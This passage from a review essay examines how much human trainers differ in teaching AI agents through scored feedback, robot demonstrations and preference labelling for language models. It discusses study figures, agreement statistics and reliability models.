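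Mistakes by the agent change feedback too. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed people six short videos of a robot arm making a salad. The robot did the job correctly in two videos, and in the others it missed a cup, poured from an empty one, spilled onions, or added dishwasher pods. Thirty-two people could either rate the robot as good or bad or tell it which movement to make, and another 30 typed comments. When the robot made a mistake, people marked a shorter part of the video as the part their feedback referred to, gave instructions more often than ratings, and wrote longer comments. Only the group that chose between ratings and instructions also spent more time on the mistakes.

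The attempt with the dishwasher pods was a partial exception, since more people simply rated it as bad. One person in this group explained that the robot's movements were fine but it lacked a concept, which is hard to teach by telling it where to move. No robot learned from this feedback, so the study doesn't show whether people's responses to mistakes were good teaching.

If feedback depends on how the agent is doing, a trainer's skill is harder to separate from luck. The same trainer gives different feedback to an agent that happens to start badly than to one that starts well, and the difference can last for the rest of the session. Rerunning the training algorithm on the recorded feedback would not remove this luck, because the trainer was responding to the original agent.

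### Different people judging the same games

Cederborg and colleagues avoided this problem by showing everyone the same Pac-Man videos. They then trained agents on each person's judgements combined with the game's points, repeating the training 30 times per person. These agents averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on the other over 1,000 games of learning, compared with 426 and 354 for agents that learned without a teacher.

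Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the trainers differed. Across all people and runs, scores had a standard deviation of 15.4 points on the first board and 56.9 on the second. For agents with no teacher, or with a simulated one whose judgements never changed, the standard deviation between runs was 10 to 12 points on the first board and 27 to 37 on the second. If luck affects runs with human judgements about as much, subtracting the variance of these runs from the total variance leaves a standard deviation between trainers of about 10 to 12 points on the first board and 44 to 50 on the second.

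On the first board, the average trainer added 36 points, and nearly everyone would have helped. On the second, the average trainer added 59 points, but someone slightly more than one standard deviation below average would have added nothing. The differences between trainers come from how they judged, not from the agents' early luck. However, nobody judged the videos twice under the same instructions, so the differences include how each person happened to judge that day.

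The simulated teacher did worse than the average volunteer, with 444 and 372. It was perfectly consistent and could win every game, but it criticised every move that departed from its one way of winning, whereas people accepted several good ways to play.

### Fifty trainers and six cognitive tests

In *GUIDE*, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict who would teach well. Its 50 trainers knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks. They spent ten minutes giving feedback in each of three games: bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and chasing an opponent in hide-and-seek. Trainers moved the mouse up and down in a window to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The system added these scores to the game's own rewards. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to imitate the trainer's scoring, then took over for another ten minutes.

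Before the training, everyone took six short tests:

- lining up a ball with a target by eye
- clicking as soon as the screen changed colour
- predicting where a moving ball would go
- picking out a shape that could not be rotated to match another
- finding the piece that fitted a given shape
- recognising a maze after watching an agent move through it

Averaged over all 50 trainers, the agents clearly beat the same learning algorithm without human feedback in the two maze games. They also beat an updated version of TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well. The agents of the 15 people with the best test results did better than the average for all 50 and came closer to agents trained on a detailed reward formula written by experts. Since the 50 include the top 15, the gap between the top 15 and the other 35 must be about 1.4 times the gap between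 the top 15 and the overall average.

We can't tell how strongly the tests predicted teaching, because the reported correlation is impossible. Zhang and colleagues give a "Pearson correlation coefficient of 7.522" between people's test rankings and their agents' performance, with a p-value of 0.001, but a correlation can't be greater than 1. The preprint and the published conference paper contain the same figure. A misplaced decimal point doesn't fit the reported p-value, since a correlation of 0.75 among 50 people would give a p-value far below 0.001. If the p-value is right and comes from the usual test, the correlation would be about 0.45, and test results would account for about a fifth of the variation between agents. This estimate is unreliable, though, because the p-value may also be wrong.

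This is a pity, because the tests could have shown that differences between trainers are not just luck. People took them before training began, so an agent's luck in training can't have affected the results. The comparison between the top 15 and all 50 suggests that the differences are not just luck, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeat sessions with the same trainers, which would show how stable the differences are.

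The mental rotation and shape-fitting tests were the best predictors overall. Each had six questions with three possible answers each, so someone guessing would get two right on average. Comparing six tests with three game scores and a total gives 24 correlations, and about one of these would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

Reaction time was related to performance in hide-and-seek, the fastest game, and the system may be partly responsible. It assumed that everyone's feedback arrived one second late in the maze games and two seconds late in bowling. The researchers had chosen these delays after trying the system themselves. The system would apply a slower trainer's feedback to the wrong actions, even if her judgement was excellent. She might do as well as anyone if the delay were fitted to each person.

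Zhang and colleagues also counted how many trainers got their agents to various scores after 2, 6, 10 and 20 minutes. In bowling, similar shares of trainers reached these scores with *GUIDE* and with the TAMER version. In the two maze games, more trainers reached them with *GUIDE*. The paper shows the shares only as curves, but the pattern suggests that a better algorithm can help more trainers reach an acceptable result, even if it doesn't make them equally good.

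### Thirty-six ways to score a card game

In *GUIDE*, trainers may have differed in attention, speed or judgement. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), looked at differences that remain when trainers are attentive, consistent and share the same goal. They asked 36 people to score a robot playing Set, a game in which the player has to find a set of three cards among twelve. Each card has a number, shape, colour and fill. Three cards form a set if each of these features is either the same on all three cards or different on each. Every board had exactly one set.

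The robot's choices followed a script, and each person gave 34 of them a score from 1 to 10. Almost everyone gave a correct answer full marks. Wrong answers got 4.2 on average, but people disagreed about which ones deserved partial credit. Some gave more credit when more of the three cards belonged to the correct set, which the researchers call c. Others gave more when more of the four features followed the rules, which they call f. The researchers fitted a formula to each person's scores:

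score = constant + βc × c + βf × f

On average, the formulas explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores. For nine people, only c had a statistically significant effect, for seven only f did, and for 20 both did.

Georgiou and colleagues used each formula to score choices on 10 million simulated boards, with eight cards each to keep the problem manageable. They trained one neural network per person to predict the scores from the cards alone. Each network then played by picking the three cards with the highest predicted score, much as TAMER picks an action. On 1,000 new boards, the networks found the set 62.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 41 points and a range from 3.2% to 100%. Guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time. The largest standard deviation possible with this average and range is about 47 points, so most networks must have either nearly mastered the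 game or learned almost nothing.

The likely reason is that one kind of partial credit is easier to learn from than the other. A network can work out f from the three chosen cards, but working out c also requires identifying the correct set, which is the task it is being trained to do. The trainers could easily count the correct cards because their screens highlighted the answer. If this explanation is right, the people who gave credit only for c were using a method that would suit a learner who could also see the answer.

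Familiarity with machine learning, AI or Set made no significant difference (p = 0.13, 0.25 and 0.27 respectively). Only 12 of the 36 people knew machine learning well or fairly well, however, and the test statistic implies that if one person were picked at random from each group, the same group would come out ahead about 65% of the time. A real difference of that size could go undetected in so small a sample.

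The study has other limits. The networks learned from formulas rather than from anyone's actual scores. These formulas extended 34 scores to millions of boards and removed every slip and change of mind. This isolates the effect of a scoring strategy, but a real trainer's results would also depend on how consistently she applied it. Only one network was trained per person, so some failures may be due to bad luck in training. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole range from 3% to 100%, but it could easily change the order of people in between.

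## People who demonstrate a task

Trainers who demonstrate a task show the agent everything they do, including pauses, detours and corrections they never meant to teach, whereas trainers who score an agent give it only their judgements.

### How habits get into a policy

In its simplest form, behavioural cloning looks for the policy π that makes the average of

(π(s) − a)²

as small as possible, where s is a recorded state and a is what the trainer did in it. If the trainer did different things in the same state, the error is smallest when the policy does the average of them. Say a bottle stands between the robot arm and the mug, and the trainer goes around it on the left in half of her recordings and on the right in the other half. The average of the two is straight into the bottle. The same thing happens when two trainers each have a consistent route but the routes differ and someone pools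 their recordings.

Pauses cause a similar problem. If the robot records 20 steps per second and the trainer hesitates above the mug for two seconds, the recording contains about 40 steps in which the arm stays still and one in which it moves on, all from nearly the same state. Averaging these actions gives about a fortieth of the normal speed, so the robot creeps or gets stuck. A learner with memory can avoid this by taking into account how long the arm has been still.

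Detours are less harmful, since a robot that copies one still gets to the mug. But at every extra step, a small error could move the arm to a position that no demonstration covered. If a policy makes an unrecoverable error in 0.5% of steps, it completes 143 steps about 49% of the time and 304 steps about 22% of the time. Real policies recover from many errors, so a slow demonstration probably lowers the success rate by less than this.

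### Six operators

Those two lengths come from robomimic, a collection of demonstrations that researchers still use to study differences between demonstrators. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues had six people steer simulated robot arms with their smartphones while watching a video stream in a browser. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and the researchers labeled these pairs "better", "okay" and "worse". Each person gave 50 successful demonstrations of each single-arm task. In the Can task, the robot moves a drink can from one bin to another, and in the harder Square task, it fits a square nut onto a rod. One experienced operator provided a separate set of 200 demonstrations per task.

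The researchers then trained policies with plain cloning and with a version that has memory, a recurrent network that takes earlier steps into account. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs:

| Demonstrations | Can, plain | Can, with memory | Square, plain | Square, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the worse pair | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| 100 from the okay pair | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
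| 100 from the better pair | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| 200 from the worse and better pairs | 76.0 | 100 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| 200 from the okay and better pairs | 90.7 | 100 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| 300 from all six people | 86.0 | 100 | 52.7 | 78.0 |
| 200 from one expert | 95.3 | 100 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

With plain cloning, the gap in success rate between the better and worse pairs was 26.6 percentage points on the Can task and 36.7 on the Square task. These pairs' success rates had standard deviations of at most 4.3 points between training runs, so luck in training can't explain the gaps. Adding memory reduced the gap to 7.3 points on the Can task but only to 26.7 on the Square task. Even the remaining gap on the Can task would be large in a factory, since the worse pair's policies failed 8% of the time and the better pair's 0.7%.

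The worse pair's recordings were about twice as long as the better pair's, averaging 304 steps against 143 on the Can task and 357 against 185 on the Square task. Plain cloning therefore had about twice as many examples from the worse pair but still learned less from them. Memory may help on the Can task because hesitation was much of what the slower operators did wrong, but it can't supply the precision needed to fit a nut onto a rod in the Square task.

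Policies trained on the 300 demonstrations from six people performed worse than those trained on the 200 from one expert. On the Square task, their success rate was 26 percentage points lower with plain behavioral cloning and 6 points lower when the policies had memory. Even with memory, the difference was 30 points on a two-arm robot task that used camera images, where policies succeeded 72% of the time after learning from two proficient operators and 42% after learning from pairs of mixed ability.

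The effect of adding a weak trainer's demonstrations depends on the learner. When the researchers added the worse pair's 100 demonstrations to the better pair's, plain cloning lost 7.3 points on the Can task and 12 on the Square task. The learner with memory gained 7.3 points on the Square task, almost as much as the 8 points it gained from the okay pair's demonstrations. Another 100 demonstrations from the better pair might have helped more than either of these additions, but the researchers didn't test this.

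### What pairs of operators can show

All the demonstrations succeeded, so the gaps come from differences in how people did the task. But the comparison is weak evidence of how much individual trainers differ, because each policy learned from two people at once. One of the two worse operators may have been much worse than the other, or both may have been consistent but used routes that didn't mix well with each other. The three training runs also used the same recordings, so they don't show how much a person's demonstrations vary from one day to the next.

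The researchers chose people with different amounts of experience, which tends to make the gaps larger than among six people picked at random. Their labels may also mix experience with quality, since "adequate" describes how well someone does a task. The operators were tens to several thousand miles from the computer running the simulation. Those far away may have had more lag, and the resulting hesitation would look like a lack of skill.

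In *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration* (Rana, Chen and colleagues, 2019), nine people guided a real robot arm by hand through four tasks, such as closing a box lid and drawing an S-shaped curve. Three had never worked with a robot, three had worked with robots but not taught them by hand, and three had taught robots this way before. The researchers trained four learning algorithms separately on each person's demonstrations, and online workers rated 720 videos of the results. Performance correlated with the demonstrator's experience, even though people could repeat a demonstration until they were satisfied with it. But with three people at each level, one unusually good or bad teacher could have produced much of the correlation.

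Differences between demonstrations still matter for newer policies, though these might be expected to cope better with uneven demonstrators. A diffusion policy, for example, starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a short sequence of actions. It can commit to the left or the right of the bottle instead of averaging the two. Even so, the diffusion policies in the mug-in-box study by Yamaguchi and colleagues did about 14 points better with expert demonstrations than with novice ones. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) also reports that policies improved when the researchers removed low-quality demonstrations from robomimic data.

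A newer policy can even be less tolerant of bad data. In *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, Bassi (2026) compared a diffusion policy with an older cloning method on the Can task, using demonstrations by partly trained software agents. Only 18% of these demonstrations succeeded. Trained on just the successful ones, the older method succeeded 89.2% of the time and the diffusion policy 54.4%. When the failures were included, these rates fell to 38% and 12%. Bassi suspects that the format of the recorded actions put the diffusion policy at a disadvantage. Failed attempts by software are also quite different from slow but successful ones by people, so we can't infer from these results how a diffusion policy would do with the six operators' demonstrations.

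### Passers-by and medical students

Robomimic's operators gave 50 demonstrations per task, but the owner of a household robot might have the patience for only one. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) stopped 40 people in the atrium of a university building, none of them familiar with robots. After up to three minutes of practice with a game controller, each person had one attempt to make a robot arm fetch a jar of topping and pour it over ice cream.

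Thirty-four of the 40 succeeded, by many different routes. Some of this variety probably reflects which topping people wanted more than how they moved, since the four toppings were in different places. In three of the six failures, the jar fell on the way to the ice cream, and in two, the gripper didn't pick it up properly.

Many of the movements that looked clumsy had a purpose. Fourteen people shook the jar slightly to check that the gripper held it firmly, and 17 poured out a little topping first to see whether the jar was in the right place. One person failed to pour, returned the arm to its starting position and repeated the whole task. These checks are sensible for a person, but a cloned policy could learn to shake the jar without learning to check the result. Yu and colleagues conclude that adding random noise to perfect demonstrations is a poor way to imitate real beginners. They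 didn't train a policy to do the task, so the study doesn't measure how well people teach.

Long, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Embodied Intelligence with Interactive Simulation Environment for Surgical Robot Learning*, compared what experts and non-experts taught a simulated surgical robot, which had to pick up a needle and carry it to a target. The experts were four medical students who had trained in robotic surgery and were fluent with the simulator. The non-experts were four engineering students with some experience of it. Each person gave 25 successful demonstrations, and a computer script generated another 100.

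The learner first cloned the demonstrations and then practised by trial and error, with a penalty for departing from what the demonstrator had done. Its success rates, averaged over four training runs, were:

| Demonstrations | After 50 rounds of training | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 89.7% | 99.3% |
| Engineering students | 66.3% | 86.7% |
| Script | 43.2% | 93.2% |

The demonstrations were similar in length, averaging 113 steps for the medical students, 117 for the engineering students and 109 for the script, and the needle's paths were also similar. The script's demonstrations were the most efficient, but policies trained on them performed worst at first, perhaps partly because the script never fumbled. After 50 rounds, a policy trained on human demonstrations could miss the needle, try again and succeed, while one trained on the script missed and didn't recover.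 Some human fumbling can therefore be useful if it shows the robot how to recover.

The medical students' advantage is harder to explain. They knew more about surgery, but they may also have been more used to the simulator, and there were only four people in each group. Practice by the robot reduced the gap, but the engineering students' demonstrations were still 12.6 points behind after 100 rounds.

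### How much of the skill belongs to the tool

A better interface can make a novice look like a better teacher. In a study by Yamaguchi and colleagues, 18 novices practised until they had succeeded 20 times, then made 100 attempts each. The six who saw an ordinary picture of the robot hand produced 320 successful demonstrations, while the six who saw it as dots, with the thumb and index finger emphasised, produced 441. The second group's movements were also more consistent. They came close to the experts on one measure, how much the abruptness of the hand's movement varied between demonstrations.

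Whether they were better teachers depends on what the researchers hold fixed. In an equal number of attempts, they produced 38% more usable demonstrations. But with equal numbers of demonstrations, policies trained on theirs did worse than policies trained on the experts'. Within 200 time steps, the gap was 14.3 points for a policy that observed a point cloud and 4.7 points for one that observed the dots. At 400 steps, the gap for the policy that observed the dots was 12.7 points, so observing the dots had mainly narrowed the gap in fast completions.

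A likely explanation is that people use whatever they can see. If an operator lines up the mug by watching two dots, a policy that also observes the dots has the information that explains her movements. Her movements may look arbitrary in the data for a policy that doesn't observe the dots, even if she did the same thing every time.

Novices clearly differed in task skill even when they used the same interface. Among the six who saw the ordinary hand, success rates had a standard deviation of 26 points, while chance alone would produce about 5 points over 100 attempts. The researchers pooled each group's demonstrations before they trained the policies, so the results don't show whether these people also differed in teaching skill.

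Software can also help people steer a robot. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), people used a robot to fit gears together, with and without software that assisted their movements. The researchers picked five of these people at random and trained policies on equal numbers of successful demonstrations from each condition. The assisted demonstrations produced better policies, apparently because people's alignment, timing and approach varied less.

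Another option is to let people take over when the robot goes wrong, so that they demonstrate what to do where it needs help. In the three-operator study *I3L*, the operators' cumulative shares of intervention differed by up to 18.5 percentage points after the first round and by about 8 after the third. The operators had become more alike in how often they stepped in, but this doesn't show that their robots worked equally well.

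### Measuring the quality of a demonstration

Recognising good demonstrations before training a policy on them would let learners give the bad ones less weight and let trainers find out what to do differently.

Consistency is the measure with the most direct support. In *Consistency Matters*, Sakr, Van der Loos and colleagues (2024) had 24 people teach a robot to press a button and 30 teach another to pick up and place an object, in both cases by moving its arm by hand. They described each demonstration by features such as the length of the path, its jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), the effort in the joints and how early an observer could guess the goal. They sorted the demonstrations into a consistent and an inconsistent group and trained models on each. Consistency predicted 70% of success rates in the first study and 89% in the second, and did about as well for situations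 the demonstrations hadn't covered.

Sakr and colleagues look at how much these features vary because their absolute values depend on the task. In a cramped space, everyone's path is longer. Yamaguchi and colleagues turned the idea into a simple number for each person, the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean

If someone's paths are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres long, the coefficient of variation is 0.05. If they are 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 metres long, it is 0.25. A trainer with a low coefficient may still teach badly, because someone who always knocks the mug against the shelf or always starts from the same place is also consistent.

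A second measure, action divergence, is the average difference between what the trained policy does in a state and what its trainer would do there. Some divergence is unavoidable if the trainer acts inconsistently in the same state. For example, if a trainer's grip angle in one state varies with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, a policy that always picks a single angle there will have an average squared error of at least 10², or 100, however long it trains. Variation between states, such as starting from many positions, adds no such error and shows the robot more of the situations it may meet.

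Action divergence also depends on what the policy can observe. If the trainer grips the mug by the handle when it points towards her and by the rim when it doesn't, a policy that observes the handle can copy her exactly. If the policy only observes where the mug is, her choices look random. The drawback is that the policy will reach states the trainer never recorded, and someone has to ask her what she would have done there.

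Researchers have looked for measures that need only a recording of the demonstration. *Learning from the Best* (2026) proposes two, on the grounds that skilled people move smoothly. Spectral arc length, which comes from rehabilitation medicine, measures how many small accelerations and hesitations the hand makes. Trajectory-envelope distance measures how far a movement strays from a smoothed copy of itself.

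Bassi tested both on robomimic's better and worse pairs. Given one Can demonstration from each pair, spectral arc length identified the worse pair's demonstration 95.2% of the time, but picking the longer recording worked 95.7% of the time. Among 40 demonstrations of similar length, spectral arc length was right only 62.8% of the time, while average jerk, a much cruder measure, was right 89.6% of the time. The Square task gave a similar result. Only seven of the 40 Can demonstrations came from the worse pair, and all 40 came from the same four people, so jerk may reflect those people's habits rather than skill in general. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* found jerk and path length unreliable across tasks.

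A measure that works for identifying skilled operators may still be bad for choosing demonstrations. Bassi took the software agents' attempts at the Can task, kept the half with the lowest trajectory-envelope distance, and trained the older kind of policy on it. The policy succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% for one trained on a random half. Picking up the can takes large movements that a smoothed copy of the trajectory can't follow closely. In at least some of the failed attempts, the arm mostly hovered in one place, so they scored as cleaner.

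Demonstrations, like trainers, can be ranked only for a particular learner. Keeping the half of the demonstrations with the least jerk made no detectable difference to the older policy, but it gave the diffusion policy a success rate of 21.2%, compared with 11.6% for a random half.

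## People who compare and rate an agent's outputs

A trainer who compares two answers from a language model reads both and picks one, which doesn't require quick reactions or a steady hand. Each trainer contributes only a list of choices, and developers pool many people's choices before they train anything, so it is hard to tell who taught well. Most of the evidence is about how often people agree with each other, which is a weaker measure of skill than one might expect.

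### A noisy judge

The usual formula for noisy answers gives the probability that a trainer prefers output A to output B as

1 / (1 + exp(−b(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the values she places on the two outputs, and b is her reliability. If b is 0 she picks at random, and if b is very large she nearly always picks the output she values more.

Suppose two trainers both value output A at 1 more than output B. One has a reliability of 2 and picks A 88% of the time. The other has a reliability of 0.5 and picks A 62% of the time. Both pick A with probability 0.881 × 0.622 = 0.548, and both pick B with probability 0.119 × 0.378 = 0.045, so they agree only 59% of the time.

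| Reliability of the two trainers | How often they agree |
|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 79% |
| 2 and 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 53% |

Low agreement therefore doesn't show that people want different things, and high agreement doesn't show that they judge well. Two trainers who always choose the longer answer agree every time, even when it is worse.

Agreement also depends on what people compare. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives the example of two similar summaries of a post about a road trip, each of which 11 people preferred. If the two are equally good, even the best judges will split like this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calculates trainers' average accuracy over many pairs. If b times the standard deviation of the gaps in value is 1, a trainer picks the better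 output about 67% of the time, and if it is 2, about 78%. Trainers who are twice as reliable or outputs that differ twice as much would give the same improvement.

A trainer's reliability, b, can't be measured from her choices alone, because doubling all of her values and halving b leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. Researchers also need outputs of known value or other people's answers about the same pairs.

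The formula also leaves out careless mistakes, because it implies that nobody gets a sufficiently obvious pair wrong. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which means that even a perfect judge would be right only 95% of the time.

### How often people agree

In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), hired labellers picked the best of four texts. They made the same choice as one of the researchers 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another, where chance would give 25%. The labellers thought the resulting summaries were good, but the researchers found them fairly poor.

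In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to close this gap by giving labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, answering their questions in a chat room, and firing the weakest. On pairs of summaries from one model, labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, and the researchers had trained the labellers to agree with them, so these figures don't show that the labellers were better judges.

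Labellers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Most of this range could come from the difficulty of the pairs rather than the labellers' skill, because the researchers' agreement with each other also ranged from about 65% to 80% depending on the pairs. When the researchers discussed the pairs, their agreement rose to about 95%. They may have pointed out things that others had missed, or simply persuaded each other.

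Two papers from 2022 show that the way a company selects people has little to do with how often they agree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labellers who had passed OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who hadn't taken it agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic chose its crowdworkers mainly by how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations with the model were. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the company's researchers agreed with these crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. But the two companies used different pairs of outputs, so the figures don't show that OpenAI had the better labellers.

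More recent studies often report kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.43. Kappa was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation and 0.35 for reports on the arts. In 2020, OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time when comparing summaries of at most 48 tokens (word pieces). Research reports are much harder to assess than such short summaries, so the experts are probably better judges than the similar agreement rates suggest.

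The same experts can agree well on one quality and poorly on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained people rated 60 emotional-support answers from language models. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 on how soothing an answer was but 0.40 on how far it endorsed what the user had said. With so few answers, the kappa for endorsement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

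Crowdworkers and general annotators tend to agree less. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 answers from AI assistants. A typical worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32 on a scale similar to kappa. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. Kappa was 0.33, and all five gave the same label about a quarter of the time.

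### Whether people agree with themselves

People may disagree because each person's choices change from one time to the next, or because each has a steady view and the views differ. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, and either explanation could produce roughly these figures. If everyone independently picked the better summary 83% of the time, two people would agree 72% of the time, and the majority of three would agree with a fourth person 78% of the time. The figures would be the same if 83% of people firmly preferred one summary in each pair and 17% firmly preferred the other. Researchers have to ask the same people again to tell which explanation is right.

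In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked which uses of a certain turn of phrase in research papers annoyed them, and some sentences came up twice without warning. They rarely found the same sentences annoying, but their answers were much more consistent with their own earlier ones than with each other's, so their disagreement was mostly a difference in taste.

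Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found much more inconsistency. They looked for cases where one person had rated two very similar items from 0 to 100. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, and in 36% of cases in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is hard to reconcile with a stable preference.

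Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median annotator in PRISM was inconsistent in 56% of cases. This fits with an overall rate of 20% only if annotators with high rates contributed a minority of the cases, so many individual rates are probably based on very few ratings.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Carelessness may push ratings in one direction. If so, adding annotators wouldn't cancel out the error. Part of the difference could also come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly every request above 90 can rarely give two requests scores 15 points apart. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, but with only about seven similar pairs per person, the study could easily have missed a modest link.

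### Estimating one person's reliability

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measured people's reliability separately from what they want. Seven people judged paths across a grid of coloured tiles. The screen showed how many points each colour was worth and how long each path spent on it, so everyone judged by the same known standard, and wrong answers were mistakes rather than differences in preference.

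Each person gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five scoring rules. The researchers estimated b from four of the rules and tested whether the estimate helped a learner work out the fifth. It helped with demonstrations (p = 0.02), but not detectably with comparisons (p = 0.34), because people answered those almost perfectly. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating difficult, with slippery controls and six moves per second, while comparisons had no time limit. A single b per person would not have captured how much more reliable the same people were at comparing than at demonstrating. The paper doesn't give individual values of b, and comparisons this easy would have shown little difference between people anyway.

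In their simulations, overestimating b did more harm than underestimating it. If a learner assumes b is 5, it expects a person to choose the worse of two outputs whose values differ by 1 only 0.7% of the time, so one slip is strong evidence for the wrong values. If it assumes b is 1, it expects that mistake 27% of the time, and the slip matters much less.

With language models there is usually no known standard. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025) use a simpler model of a trainer, who judges a certain share of pairs carefully and chooses at random for the rest. They calculate how many labels an expert would have to check to tell a careful trainer from a careless one. On three of four datasets, the expert would need to check between 100 and 500 labels per trainer, even when the test used the exact share of people who would prefer each answer.

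Comparing a trainer's answers with an expert's is a poor way to detect carelessness, because many pairs are close. Suppose 70% of people prefer output A in each pair. An expert and a careful trainer, each drawn at random from that population, would agree 58% of the time. If the trainer flipped a coin for a fifth of the pairs, they would agree 56.4% of the time, and it would take thousands of checks to detect the difference. Showing the trainer the same pairs again works better. If careful judgements never change, a fully careful trainer repeats every answer, while the trainer who flips a coin for a fifth of the pairs repeats 90%. This measures care but not good judgement, so a trainer who always carefully picks the longer answer would get a perfect score.

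In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, one of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the eight simulated robot tasks, and contractors gave it for the others. The researcher and the contractors cannot be compared directly, because they never taught the same task and each task had only one training run with human feedback.

The paper compares people with a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, a human answer was usually between half as useful and just as useful as one of the program's. People did better than the program with a four-legged robot, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer clips in which it stood upright. On most of the Atari games, people did similarly to the program or slightly worse. The researchers suggest several reasons, including mistakes, an uneven pace of work, and inconsistency between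 contractors who were teaching the same agent.

### Why some people judge better than others

Expertise may explain why some raters do better than others. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 people recruited online sorted texts into categories that other coders had already applied. The recruits consistently agreed with those coders less than the coders agreed with each other. However, the coders may have agreed more because they knew the categories, rather than because they knew more about the subject.

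The time raters spend may also matter. The contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per comparison, which is reasonable for clips lasting one or two seconds. Checking the facts in a chatbot's answer takes much longer. Anthropic's researchers didn't expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred answers with links that didn't work. *HumanAgencyBench* suggests that its crowdworkers may have had too little knowledge or spent too little time, but it doesn't test either explanation.

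People who don't check an answer have to judge it by surface features such as length. Labellers preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' best model to human-written ones about 70% of the time, and correcting for length lowered that figure by about five percentage points. The labellers may have been partly right to favour longer summaries, since these can cover more of the post.

A confident tone may be more dangerous than length. Anthropic's reward model scored a fluent but inaccurate account of US presidential elections much higher than an answer that admitted not knowing. Among other mistakes, the account gave the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. Anthropic's researchers wrote the account, and it was unlike the model's training text, so crowdworkers might not have preferred it.

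The same reward model picked the better answer in 86% of these test comparisons, while people tested by another research group averaged 75%. It had learned from crowdworkers who agreed with Anthropic's researchers only 63% of the time, so many of their errors must have cancelled out. Its three most confident mistakes all involved answers that sounded knowledgeable but were misleading. If crowdworkers tend to trust such answers, more comparisons from them won't correct this kind of mistake.

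There is less evidence about fatigue. Liu and colleagues name exhaustion as a cause of bad labels, and *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* limited people to 20 texts per task to avoid it, but neither paper measures how judgement changes over a working day. Standards can also shift over weeks. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by including the same kind of comparison in most batches, and found that labellers' preferences stayed about the same.

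Finally, people interpret the same instructions differently. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, imagine someone who tells a chatbot that they are tired and can't concentrate. One annotator puts accuracy first and prefers an answer that mentions depression and diabetes. Another wants the chatbot to refer people to experts and prefers an answer that sends the user to a doctor. A third cares most about reducing anxiety and prefers a reassuring answer. All three accept the same principles, and each could choose the same answer every time, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal that they interpret those principles differently.

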